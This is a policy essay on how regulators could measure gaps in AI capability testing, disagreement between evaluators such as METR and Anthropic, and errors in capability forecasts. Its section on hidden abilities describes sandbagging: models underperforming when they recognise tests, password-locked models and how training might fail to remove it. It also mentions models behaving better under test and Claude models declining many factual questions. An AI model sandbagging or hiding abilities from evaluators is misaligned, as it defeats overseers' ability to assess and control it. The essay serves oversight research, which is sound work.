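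Comparing scores from different setups is misleading. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, put the model's 99.9% among its headline results, and news outlets compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts. Sol's score came from the standard setup, on games that ARC Prize doesn't publish. Astra scored 62.7% on the same setup and games, so the model itself accounts for 55 points of the 92-point gap, and the change of harness accounts for the other 37.

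### What an outside team can add on a fixed budget

A regulator can quantify the gap by giving an independent team the model, the developer's recorded score and a fixed budget of staff hours, computing and attempts. The team tries to raise the score, and the regulator measures the improvement on tasks held back until the end. Fixing the budget lets the regulator apply the same rule to every developer.

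ARC Prize's competition comes close to such an arrangement by giving every entrant the same hardware and time. Faisal reports that 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries across this year's two contests, and that the winner on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.6%. Most open-weight models on ARC Prize's own list scored below 6%. Those weren't the models the winners used, so the difference is only a rough measure of the gap, but it suggests how much determined outsiders can add to a modest model.

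The result would depend heavily on who did the work. Teams vary widely in skill, and hiring one team yields only that team's result, whereas a contest reports the best of thousands. Some improvements are trivial once someone has noticed them, like OpenAI's two settings, while others need months of engineering, like Frieder's system. A small measured gain could therefore mean that the developer tested well or that the regulator hired the wrong people.

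A regulator could check the team by giving it some models with deliberately hidden abilities. If the team recovered 80% of the hidden performance on average, a 10-point gain on a real model would suggest a gap of about 12.5 points. This correction is crude because it assumes ordinary under-elicitation resembles the planted kind. But if the team recovered only 20%, its results on real models would clearly not be reassuring.

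### Whether the score is still rising

A regulator can also look at how much the testers' last increase in effort raised the score. If the last doubling of a model's thinking time added five points, the testers stopped too early to find the limit of its ability. If several doublings add nothing, more thinking time has stopped helping, though other kinds of effort might still raise the score.

final slope = (last score − previous score) ÷ extra effort between them

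ARC Prize published the figures needed to try this on GPT-6 Astra:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Gain over previous level | Cost of the standard run | Adapter score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | – | $48,090 | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 16.2 | $40,705 | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 4.5 | $37,317 | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 3.4 | $26,098 | 98.6% |

The standard score was still rising at the highest setting, so anyone applying a rule that required a flat curve would have correctly concluded that the test had not found the model's limit.

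But the curve badly understates how much higher the score could go. The last gain was about three-quarters of the one before. If later gains kept shrinking at that rate, they would add another 10.5 points in total, and the score would level off at about 73%. With the adapter, the same model scored 99.9%. With reasoning turned off, the model with the adapter still scored 96.7%, as TNW noted, 34 points above the standard score at maximum reasoning. A curve that flattens as one kind of effort increases shows only that more of that effort won't help, so its final slope can't replace an outside team that is free to change the setup.

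Measuring effort in money gives the slope the wrong sign in this example, because at higher settings Astra solved the games in fewer moves and the whole run cost less. The named settings aren't equal steps either, and only OpenAI knows how much computing separates them. Doublings of the computing allowed per task would be a better unit, if the developer can measure it.

A regulator also should not accept a flat stretch at the start of a curve as evidence that further attempts would add little. Suppose a model solves a task in 5% of its attempts. Going from one attempt to two raises the chance of at least one success by less than 5 points, to 9.75%. Going from 16 attempts to 32 raises it by nearly 25 points, from 56% to 81%. The gain from doubling falls below 5 points again only after 64 attempts. A rule that called any gain under 5 points flat would therefore let a tester stop after two attempts.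 The rule should require a minimum total effort first, and then several flat doublings in a row.

Sometimes there is no curve because the model was tested at only one effort level. When Claude Opus 5 came out in July 2026, ARC Prize ran it on ARC-AGI-3 at a single level because the testing window was short, according to its page on *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The model's one score, 30.2%, gives no slope. A regulator should treat a missing slope as a steep one, much as banking supervisors count a missing loss figure as an exception.

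### Abilities hidden on purpose

All these methods assume that a model performs as well as its setup allows. A model might instead do worse because it is being tested, which researchers call sandbagging. Evaluations have recognisable features, such as artificial scenarios and direct requests to do something dangerous. Training can make a model's behaviour depend on these features, and a capable model may also be able to work out that a high score on a dangerous task would lead to restrictions. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an analysis from a non-profit that studies how to control untrusted AI, compares testing such a model to a warden asking a prisoner to attempt an escape "so I can see how clever you are".

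A model can also score below its ability without any strategy to do so. Because it learned from human writing, it may copy the mistakes a person would make, and traces of its safety training may remain in the helpful-only version.

Researchers can't test elicitation methods on natural cases of sandbagging, because they don't know what those models can do. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) by training language models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They therefore knew the models' full ability in advance, and then tried to recover it without the password, as an evaluator would have to.

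Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered the full ability, and it sometimes brought back other locked skills that the demonstrations didn't cover. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to score the model's answers, often worked too, but less reliably. One likely reason is that it can reinforce only what the model tries. If a locked model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, there is less than a 10% chance that a hundred attempts will include a success to reinforce.

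These results are encouraging, but demonstrations need someone who can already do the task, so a regulator worried about abilities beyond those of its own experts would have none to offer. Redwood Research adds that every model in such an experiment underperforms by design, and a model that learned from ordinary training to underperform might do so by a different mechanism. It expects elicitation not to depend much on the mechanism, and thinks that success across several different kinds of planted underperformance would be fairly strong evidence. The experiments also can't cover an ability that nobody knows how to bring out, because the researchers need a known full score for comparison.

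Evaluators can look for signs of sandbagging in the scores themselves. A model that scores well below the trend set by its predecessors deserves a closer look, so a rule about benchmark residuals should cover negative ones as well as positive. Failing easy questions while passing hard ones is also suspicious, because models usually do better on easy questions. Redwood Research points out that if a model sandbags on only a few tasks, the dip in its scores stands out, and if it sandbags on many, ordinary training will probably remove the habit. These checks are weaker for unfamiliar skills, because nobody knows what a normal score would be.

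Redwood Research judged that the models of the time could barely reason about deception in this way and so were unlikely to sandbag selectively. That judgement needs regular review. In late November 2026 Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, listed sandbagging among the things GPT-6.2 Astra's users have to worry about. A commentator's warning doesn't establish that the model hides dangerous abilities from evaluators, but it is reason enough not to assume that it doesn't.

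### When elicitation sets a limit on risk

Besides revealing extra ability, elicitation can support an upper limit on it, so that a developer can say users won't get more out of the model than the testers did. Redwood Research asks when elicitation justifies such a limit, and divides the problem into what people might do with the model and what the model might do by itself.

To test what human attackers could get a model to do, a developer could hire 100 full-time contractors to try to misuse it. They would outnumber a lone terrorist, would probably be more skilled, and could read the same published research on how to improve a model. If they fail, a lone terrorist should fail too. That result may not hold for long, since someone may publish a better harness next month. If the model stays on the developer's own servers, the developer can repeat the tests as methods improve and add protections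 in time. Once the weights are public, the contractors would have to match the efforts of everyone working on machine learning, which Redwood Research considers probably impossible.

ARC-AGI-3 gives some reason to doubt even the favourable case. OpenAI has more expertise than any lone attacker, yet its two settings recovered only 30% of the improvement that Zeng and colleagues got from the same model. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because OpenAI was fixing two faults rather than trying to maximise the score. Still, it shows that a well-staffed team can miss most of a gap unless someone asks it to keep looking.

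For the model's own behaviour, developers need to show either that sandbagging is unlikely or that training has removed it. Redwood Research breaks the second claim into steps, each of which can fail:

- **The training tasks must include the ones on which the model holds back.** Suppose testers have ten dangerous tasks, train on five chosen at random and measure the model on the rest. If the model holds back on only one task, there is a 50% chance that the training never touches it.
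- **The training must reward full performance.** People can't demonstrate or grade work that is beyond them. Even when a model is weaker than people overall, its best methods may be different. On a set of AI research tasks called RE-Bench, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did, so training them to copy the experts might make them worse.
- **The training must actually change the behaviour.** With few demonstrations it may not, and a model could avoid ever trying the strategies that reinforcement learning would reward. Redwood Research thinks people could often prevent this by telling the model which strategy to try and checking that it does so.

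Models may also be able to recognise their own writing, so a model trained to imitate human demonstrations could copy them faithfully and still hold back when it writes a whole answer itself. Mixing human and machine text at irregular points in the demonstrations would make it harder for the model to tell the two apart.

The argument is persuasive for tasks that experts can perform and grade, on a model that stays under the developer's control. It is much weaker for abilities beyond human level and for models whose weights have been published. Redwood Research itself calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question", and a legal rule should treat a claimed limit the same way, by requiring the developer to support it with tests on planted abilities.

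### Making low effort costly

A duty triggered by a large elicitation gap can fall on the developer that tests more carefully, because a developer that measures its own gap can keep it small by not trying. If a developer's first test gives 40% and a half-hearted second attempt gives 41%, it records a gap of one point, while a careful competitor that raises its model's score from 40% to 75% records a gap of 35 points.

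The incentive changes if the developer supplies the starting score and an outsider runs the second test. The more carefully the developer tests, the closer its score is to the best reachable, and the less the outsider can improve on it. The developer could still restrict the outsider to a weak version of the model, so the measure works only if outside evaluators are guaranteed access.

Before testing starts, the rule also has to fix the tasks, the scale for measuring the gap, the outsider's budget and the amount of training that counts as elicitation. It should guarantee the outsider a helpful-only version of the model and every setting available to paying customers, including retained reasoning. It needs a minimum effort and a stopping rule based on how fast scores are still rising when testing ends, so that neither side can declare the work finished early. It also needs a date for repeating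 the test, because a new harness can open a gap even in a model that was tested properly.

A testing budget that is fair to every developer can still be too small for some models. If the score an outside tester obtains is still rising when the money runs out, the budget was too small and the gap is at least as large as the measured gain. The duty should then stay in place while the developer pays for more testing, because otherwise a model could be exempted just for being unusually expensive to test.

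The gap should also be used alongside a capability threshold. If a developer elicits its model thoroughly, there may be almost no gap but a very high score, and the score should then determine the safeguards. A developer that tests weakly may record a score below the threshold, but the outsider's gain over that score would trigger the duty based on uncertainty.

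## Disagreement between evaluators

When an outside team gets a higher score from a model than its developer did, the higher score usually better reflects what the model can do, because the model actually completed the tasks. Other disagreements are harder to settle. Two careful teams can get different scores from the same model, or get the same score and disagree about whether the model is dangerous. An uncertainty trigger could impose an oversight duty when competent evaluators of the same model differ by more than a stated amount.

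Evaluators can disagree about a model's score on a test, whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, and whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusion. They may disagree on one of these and agree on the others, so each needs its own measure.

### One model and three evaluators

In an invented example, three evaluators test the same model's hacking ability. Each draws 100 tasks at random from the same large pool and gives the model one attempt per task. The capability threshold is a 55% success rate, and the developer has published an argument that the model is safe to release.

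| Evaluator | Score | Threshold crossed? | Developer's argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | Yes | The conclusion is probably wrong |
| B | 50% | No | The conclusion is right, but the evidence doesn't show it |
| C | 38% | No | The evidence supports the conclusion |

The scores differ partly by luck, since each evaluator drew different tasks. To remove that part, subtract the variance that luck would produce from the variance of the scores:

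variance between evaluators = variance of their scores − average sampling variance

The three scores have a variance of 144. At a success rate near 50%, 100 tasks give a sampling variance of about 24, in squared percentage points. Subtracting this leaves 120, whose square root is about 11, so the evaluators typically differ by about 11 points for reasons such as their prompts or tools. If the scores had been 54%, 50% and 46%, their variance would have been only 16, which chance could easily explain, and the measure would be zero.

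A duty might begin when this figure exceeds 5 points. If the evaluators' methods were equivalent, the duty would still begin about 14% of the time with 100 tasks each, but less than 1% of the time with 400. Longer tests help much less in detecting real disagreement, because there are still only three evaluators and their scores may happen to be close together. When the true difference is 11 points, the rule detects it 71% of the time with 100 tasks each and 78% with 400.

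For verdicts, researchers often use an agreement coefficient such as Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement they observe with the amount that chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when evaluators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. Suppose three evaluators judge whether each of ten models has crossed the threshold. They all agree that two have and six haven't. Of the other two models, one gets two votes for "crossed" and the other gets one. Each model gives three pairs of verdicts, so there are 30 pairs, of which four disagree, or 13.3%. Nine of the 30 individual verdicts are "crossed", so two verdicts drawn at random would differ 43.4% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 13.3 ÷ 43.4, or 0.69. Krippendorff usually advises relying on data only when alpha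 is above 0.8, and drawing only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.8.

Alpha cannot trigger a duty for a single model. With three verdicts, a two-to-one split always gives zero, and a unanimous verdict leaves alpha undefined because the formula divides by expected disagreement, which is then zero. Alpha can also be low despite high agreement when dangerous models are rare. If three evaluators clear ten models with a single dissenting vote, 28 of the 30 pairs of verdicts on the same model agree, but alpha is zero. It is better suited to checking a panel's reliability over several years.

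For a single model, disagreement between evaluators would itself have to trigger the duty, and the law would have to fix the number of evaluators, because adding more makes a wrong finding more likely. If each evaluator has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a safe model has crossed the threshold, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 27% with three evaluators and 41% with five.

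Judgements about an argument are harder to reduce to a number, but evaluators can record them in a standard form. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) provides a usable model. For each of the developer's claims, it rates the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and the reviewers' agreement. It also grades each objection. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim without affecting the main conclusion, while a critical issue is likely to affect the conclusion too. In the invented example, evaluator B raises a significant issue and evaluator A a critical one. Any critical issue could trigger a duty, provided the evaluator states what evidence would resolve it. An auditor couldn't recalculate such a judgement but could check that the evaluator had explained it.

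### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

That 2025 review agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful action that the model takes on its own initiative. In March 2026 METR reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6, though it worried that the model might have behaved better because it recognised the tests.

Evaluators disagreed more sharply about automated research. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the company's tests of autonomous work were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

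METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found Anthropic's employee survey inadequate as evidence. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 49% and at 1% would have given the same answer. Five employees initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been considering a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The survey's opening line described it as a main input for "ruling out or in" the next safety level. METR's earlier experiments on programmers had also led it to doubt that people can judge AI's effect on their own work. METR thought Anthropic's question was too narrow as well, because research could speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering and ran and analysed every experiment, even if people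 still chose the direction of the research.

Yet METR accepted the conclusion, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated an important field of research. Without that outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed.

Anthropic responded at this stage by correcting its statement that no participant thought the model met the threshold, because one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR expected the company to fix this, and prepared an updated review with one fewer significant issue and one fewer minor one. METR also published the original review and advised people to read the original.

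Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered models up to 15 July and used an updated threshold for automated AI research. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company regarded a doubling in the pace of progress as "a potential early warning" rather than proof that the danger had arrived. Anthropic also used a new test of whether models could diagnose problems from its own past research. Its best internal model solved 62.8%, below the 85% that Anthropic thought would indicate a full substitute for its research staff. According to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company again rated the risk low, but with "noticeably less conviction" because its best task-based tests had saturated.

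The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but the private version also said that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

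In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In a separate assessment of October's research, published the same day, METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before.

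White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, wrote to a House of Commons committee on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with the assessment, including the later estimate that AI caused most of the acceleration. White did not concede in the letter that the July models had crossed the threshold.

A trigger based on scores would have missed this dispute, because 1.97 and "just below two" are practically the same estimate. A trigger based on critical issues would also have missed it, since both sides thought the risk of catastrophe was low. They differed only in their verdicts, because the estimate was almost exactly at the threshold of two. The policy's wording made this worse, since it counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one that it observes. Because the estimate was 1.97 and rising, a reader could reasonably say that Anthropic should have expected it to reach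 two.

### When several bodies test the same model

METR and Anthropic were mostly interpreting the same private evidence. Joint testing exercises, in which several bodies test the same model, are better evidence of how scores differ between evaluators. The international network of government AI safety institutes has run several.

Institutes from the United States, Britain, Singapore and Japan led the first joint testing exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in November 2024. According to a summary by Korea AISI, South Korea's institute, they tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three established benchmarks covering school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in many languages. These benchmarks have definite right answers, but the network's main lesson was that even minor differences in experimental design can have a large effect on results. Its findings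 are more about method than scores, so they are better evidence of why results diverge than of how far they diverge.

In the second exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages to see whether results changed with the language and whether AI graders matched human ones. The institutes concluded that grading is inherently subjective, translation is imperfect, and automatic grading has limits. Two laboratories could therefore collect identical answers from a model and still report different scores.

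The third exercise tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. Three members ran the cybersecurity part, and the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) names the EU's AI Office as one of them. The UK AI Security Institute reported that in the tests of safe behaviour, the highest pass rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. The best results on particular risks reached 60–70%, compared with about 99% in the earlier exercise on conversation. The models, topics and amounts of data had all changed, so that drop of 30 points or more doesn't measure disagreement between evaluators. AI graders also often disagreed with human ones about what the agents had done, and the institute judged that they could not yet reliably replace people.

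In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models with some safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 reasoning model behaved about as well as Anthropic's own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. On OpenAI's factual questions, Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Because the companies mostly ran different tests, their results can't be used to measure how much findings vary between laboratories. The exchange was valuable because each company looked for faults that the other's tests might not have covered.

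A regulator that wanted to measure disagreement between evaluators would need a stricter design. Several evaluators would run the same version of the model on the same tasks, first with a common setup and then each with its own. Differences in the first run would reveal mistakes and inconsistent grading, and any additional differences in the second would reflect the evaluators' skill at eliciting the model's capabilities.

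### What lies behind a disagreement

Evaluators may disagree because one has more data than the other. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI), Mowshowitz (2026) reports an estimate of about 1.7 for the speed-up in Anthropic's progress based on public models alone, and about 1.9 when the company's unreleased models were included. Two honest analysts could have reported those figures on the same day. Giving both the same data would remove the difference, so an oversight duty meant for poorly understood models shouldn't depend on this kind of disagreement.

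Evaluators who disagree may also be answering different questions. Brinsa reports that in informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast. These figures differ sixfold but are compatible, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for computers to run it, and may learn nothing from it.

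Different standards of proof are a source of apparent disagreement that is easier to overlook. Suppose two evaluators each think there is a 45% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. One might say that this hasn't been shown, while the other calls it plausible. Something like this may explain much of the dispute over Anthropic's July models, since the company's private report also called a factor above two plausible. Asking each evaluator for a probability would reveal the agreement, and lawmakers could then decide how high the probability must be to trigger the duty.

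If evaluators still disagree when they have the same evidence, question and standard, the cause is more likely to be that they don't know enough about the model. The team that assessed Anthropic's research in October 2026 nearly met this condition. Most members concluded that progress had roughly doubled, but the team would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Changing one assumption, about how task difficulty is distributed, produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

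A trigger based on disagreement can miss uncertainty that all the evaluators share. If each member of that team had published only a best guess, the guesses might all have been close to two, and the measured disagreement would have been small even though everyone was very unsure. Evaluators should therefore report ranges as well as estimates, and wide ranges that overlap completely should not count as agreement.

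### Agreement that proves little

Evaluators who use the same test are all affected by its faults. Suppose each of three evaluators has a typical error of 10 points. If their errors are independent, the average of their scores has a typical error of 5.8 points. If they use much the same tasks and software, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average has a typical error of 9.3 points. Yet the standard deviation among their scores is only about 4.5 points. Under the 5-point rule from the invented example, these evaluators would often seem to agree while all being wrong by about 10 points.

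Shared information has the same effect. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, it relied mainly on background knowledge of earlier models and on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran a small number of tests itself, with ten working days of access. This is a sensible way to get a quick second opinion on the company's reasoning, but a mistake in the benchmark scores would probably mislead both METR and Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers another part of the August report and is based only on the internal version of that report, so the reviewers could test its logic much better than its facts.

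Shared funders and social circles can also bring evaluators' views closer together. Three non-profits supported by the same foundation may all concentrate on the dangers it cares about and overlook the same others, even if nobody is trying to please it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR isn't meaningfully independent. It quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

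METR's record partly answers Gyges's objection. It publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in the spring, and in November, after Gyges wrote, it disputed the company's position on the threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would have done neither. But the objection is also about authority. Anthropic can end the arrangement, and a good record under one set of managers doesn't remove that power. Dissent from a friendly reviewer is strong evidence of a problem. For a trigger based on disagreement, the ties therefore matter mostly when the evaluators agree, because a friendly reviewer's approval is weaker evidence that there is no problem.

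### Choosing evaluators and pressing them to agree

A developer that picks its own evaluators can lower both the scores and the disagreement between them. If ten qualified evaluators' scores for a model followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, a developer that could pick the three lowest scorers would get an average about 11 points below the average for all ten. Those three scores would span only about 9 points, compared with 17 for three evaluators chosen at random. In practice, the developer can't see scores in advance, but it can learn from earlier reviews which evaluators tend to be lenient.

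Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise in testing frontier models and shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. These conditions exclude people with an obvious interest in the result, but they don't prevent a developer from choosing the more agreeable of two qualified evaluators.

A rival company or a committed opponent of AI can also have an incentive to dissent if one dissent is enough to impose a duty. If a regulator let any qualified body join the panel, its members would soon split over every strong model. Requiring evidence for each dissent helps, but choosing the panel's members before anyone tests the model helps more.

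Pressure on evaluators to converge is hard to detect because much convergence is legitimate. During the 2025 sabotage review, METR's list shrank from 17 minor and 6 significant issues to 9 and 3. Anthropic had fixed some of the problems, and some issues on the final list were new. Anyone who saw only that list would have underestimated how much the two sides had disagreed. For Mythos 5.1, METR wrote the first draft of its summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the result. Such a process can remove errors, but it can also gradually soften a dissent.

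Anthropic's staff survey had the same weakness on a smaller scale, because the company followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk. Any change of mind could therefore only reduce the apparent disagreement. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on these employees, though it received only summaries of the conversations. Following up with everyone, or with a random sample that included people who gave reassuring answers, would have corrected misunderstandings in both directions.

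The best remedy is for someone other than the developer to assign the evaluators, and for each evaluator to submit a report before seeing the others'. A regulator could draw three names at random from an approved list and give them the same model version, background documents and written question. Each would submit scores, a probability that the model had crossed the threshold, and a graded list of objections to the developer's argument. They would then exchange results, look for mistakes and file second reports explaining every change. The regulator would measure disagreement in both sets of reports. A difference that disappeared without a stated reason would still count towards triggering a duty, but one that disappeared because someone found a software fault would not.

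Evaluators who work separately would lose the chance to debug their code together, as the institutes did in the network's first exercise. Without that, some differences in the institutes' results would have come only from software faults. Evaluators could still debug together on practice tasks with an older model before the real test begins. Working separately also doesn't remove errors that come from shared methods, so at least one evaluator on each panel should have to write its own tasks.

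Part of a system for assigning reviewers already exists. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, may request an outside review of a risk report, though Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August report. The shortage of evaluators is a bigger problem. Anthropic named only METR, SecureBio and Accenture as current partners in October 2026, and SecureBio specialises in biological risks. With so few qualified evaluators for each kind of risk, random selection would often pick the same ones the developer would have chosen. Regulators may therefore have to pay for new evaluators, or train their own, before they can learn much from how often evaluators disagree.

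## Errors in predicting a model's capabilities before it is tested

One forecaster and one tester are enough to measure prediction error, whereas measuring disagreement takes several qualified evaluators. Before testing, the developer or an outside forecaster records a range for each result, such as 90% confidence that the model will score between 60% and 80% on a particular hacking test. The tester runs the tests and counts the results that fall outside their ranges. If too many do, the forecaster understood the model less well than the ranges implied, and an uncertainty trigger would impose an oversight duty.

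Forecasting a model's test scores is useful even when someone will measure them the following week, because nobody can test everything. A developer that can't predict its model's scores on known tests probably can't predict what the model will do on tasks nobody has tried, which worry regulators most.

A forecast can take account of everything known about a new model, which a public trend line does not. If a developer correctly expects a new training method to add ten points to the model's score, the score will depart from the trend but match the forecast.

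### How many misses are too many

Coverage is the share of results that fall inside their predicted ranges. Ranges given with 90% confidence should have 90% coverage in the long run, so a sound forecaster should miss about 2 results in 20. By chance, the same forecaster will miss five or more of the 20 about 4% of the time. A forecaster whose ranges have only 70% coverage in the long run will miss five or more about 76% of the time. A rule that imposed a duty at five misses in 20 would therefore catch most bad forecasters and few good ones.

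With only five forecasts, no cut-off works well:

| Forecasts | Duty begins at | Chance for a sound forecaster (90% coverage) | Chance for a poor forecaster (70% coverage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 misses | 8% | 47% |
| 5 | 3 misses | 1% | 16% |
| 20 | 5 misses | 4% | 76% |
| 100 | 16 misses | 4% | Over 99.9% |

Five ranges that all hold are weak evidence too. At 95% confidence, they are compatible with a true coverage of only 55%.

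The table assumes that each forecast succeeds or fails independently, but one unexpected ability can make several forecasts about the same model fail. If the correlation between misses is 0.3, then 20 forecasts carry about as much information about coverage as three independent ones (20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.3) ≈ 3). In a standard statistical model with this correlation, the sound forecaster's chance of missing five or more rises from 4% to about 16%, and the poor forecaster's falls from 76% to about 51%.

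A regulator therefore learns more from forecasts about several models than from extra forecasts about one. At that correlation, it would need 20 forecasts on each of about seven models to learn as much as it would from 20 independent forecasts. That could take a busy developer more than a year, and its forecasting methods would probably change in the meantime.

### A score that discourages vague ranges

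Coverage alone is easy to game. A forecaster could get exactly 90% coverage on 20 tests, without providing any information about the model's capabilities, by giving a range of 0% to 100% for 18 of them and ranges certain to be wrong for the other two.

A forecaster can judge their own uncertainty correctly and still know very little about what a model can do. For example, their 90% prediction ranges may contain 90% of results but be 60 points wide. An oversight duty should depend on how uncertain the forecaster is.

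A scoring rule can charge the forecaster for width as well as for misses. One for 90% ranges, called the interval score, is:

score = width of the range + 20 × distance by which the result missed it

Lower scores are better. A range of 60% to 80% scores 20 if the result is 72%, and 20 + 20 × 10, or 220, if the result is 90%. A range of 0% to 100% scores 100 whatever the result.

With a multiplier of 20, forecasters get the best average score by reporting what they believe. Raising the top of the range by one point always adds one point to the penalty, but it removes 20 when the result lands above the new top. Raising it therefore improves the expected score only while the chance of such a result is more than 5%. A forecaster does best by stopping where the chance is exactly 5%, and the same reasoning applies to the bottom of the range. The resulting range is the one the forecaster believes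 has a 90% chance of containing the result. Statisticians call a scoring rule that rewards accurate reporting of beliefs in this way "proper".

Suppose a forecaster's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. The correct 90% range is then 16.4 points wide, and reporting it gives an average interval score of 20.6, where lower is better. Reporting a range twice as wide gives 32.9, and reporting one half as wide gives 31.3.

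The average interval score suits an uncertainty trigger better than coverage does, because it rises both when ranges are wide and when results fall outside them. But it also depends on the tests, since anyone can give a narrow, accurate range for a test on which every recent model scores 99%. A regulator could therefore score a simple public forecast, such as the trend from earlier models, on the same tests. A developer that did no better than that forecast would have shown no special understanding of its own model.

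### How accurate past forecasts were

OpenAI described a well-known success in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4. It trained a series of small models, fitted a curve to their pretraining losses and extended the curve to the size of the planned model:

loss = a × C^b + c

Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI forecast the model's final loss using a curve fitted to small models, which used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing. On this curve, the loss falls towards a floor as the computing used in training grows. The forecast was very accurate.

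OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would succeed at writing short Python programs, using results from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. Most of the forecasts were close, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. OpenAI registered these forecasts before training finished, which was good practice, though it also chose and marked the test. It also reported a counterexample from a task about judging past decisions. Earlier models had got worse at this task as they grew, but GPT-4 did very well, so extending the earlier trend would have given the wrong forecast.

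Outsiders have less information to base predictions on. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compared six methods on 38 models and chose one that needs only public information. The method uses a model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers, and then uses that rating to predict its benchmark scores. In February 2025 Apollo used the method to forecast scores for January 2026, with separate figures for a simple scaffold and a carefully optimised one.

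By January 2026, the obvious model to check was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released two months earlier:

| Test | Forecast | Result for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs), simple scaffold | 54% | About 74% |
| SWE-bench Verified, optimised scaffold | 87% | About 81% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises), optimised scaffold | 66% | Roughly 80% |

Two of the three forecasts were too low by about 14 to 20 points, and one was 6 points too high. Apollo had warned that its method ignored recent gains from letting models reason for longer, and some of its researchers had thought the forecasts were too low.

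Apollo also forecast when the best models would reach 90%, with a 95% range for each date. For SWE-bench Verified it predicted March 2026, and Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in April. The prediction was very close, but the range ran from October 2025 to September 2027, so it was unlikely to miss. For Cybench the range began in April 2026, but in February Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly every task when it had 30 attempts at each. Whether the forecast missed depends on how many attempts are allowed, so a registered forecast has to specify that number. For RE-Bench, the set of AI research tasks, Apollo's range for matching human experts ran from August 2025 to May 2033. The width of that range reflects real uncertainty, but it leaves a regulator with almost nothing to act on.

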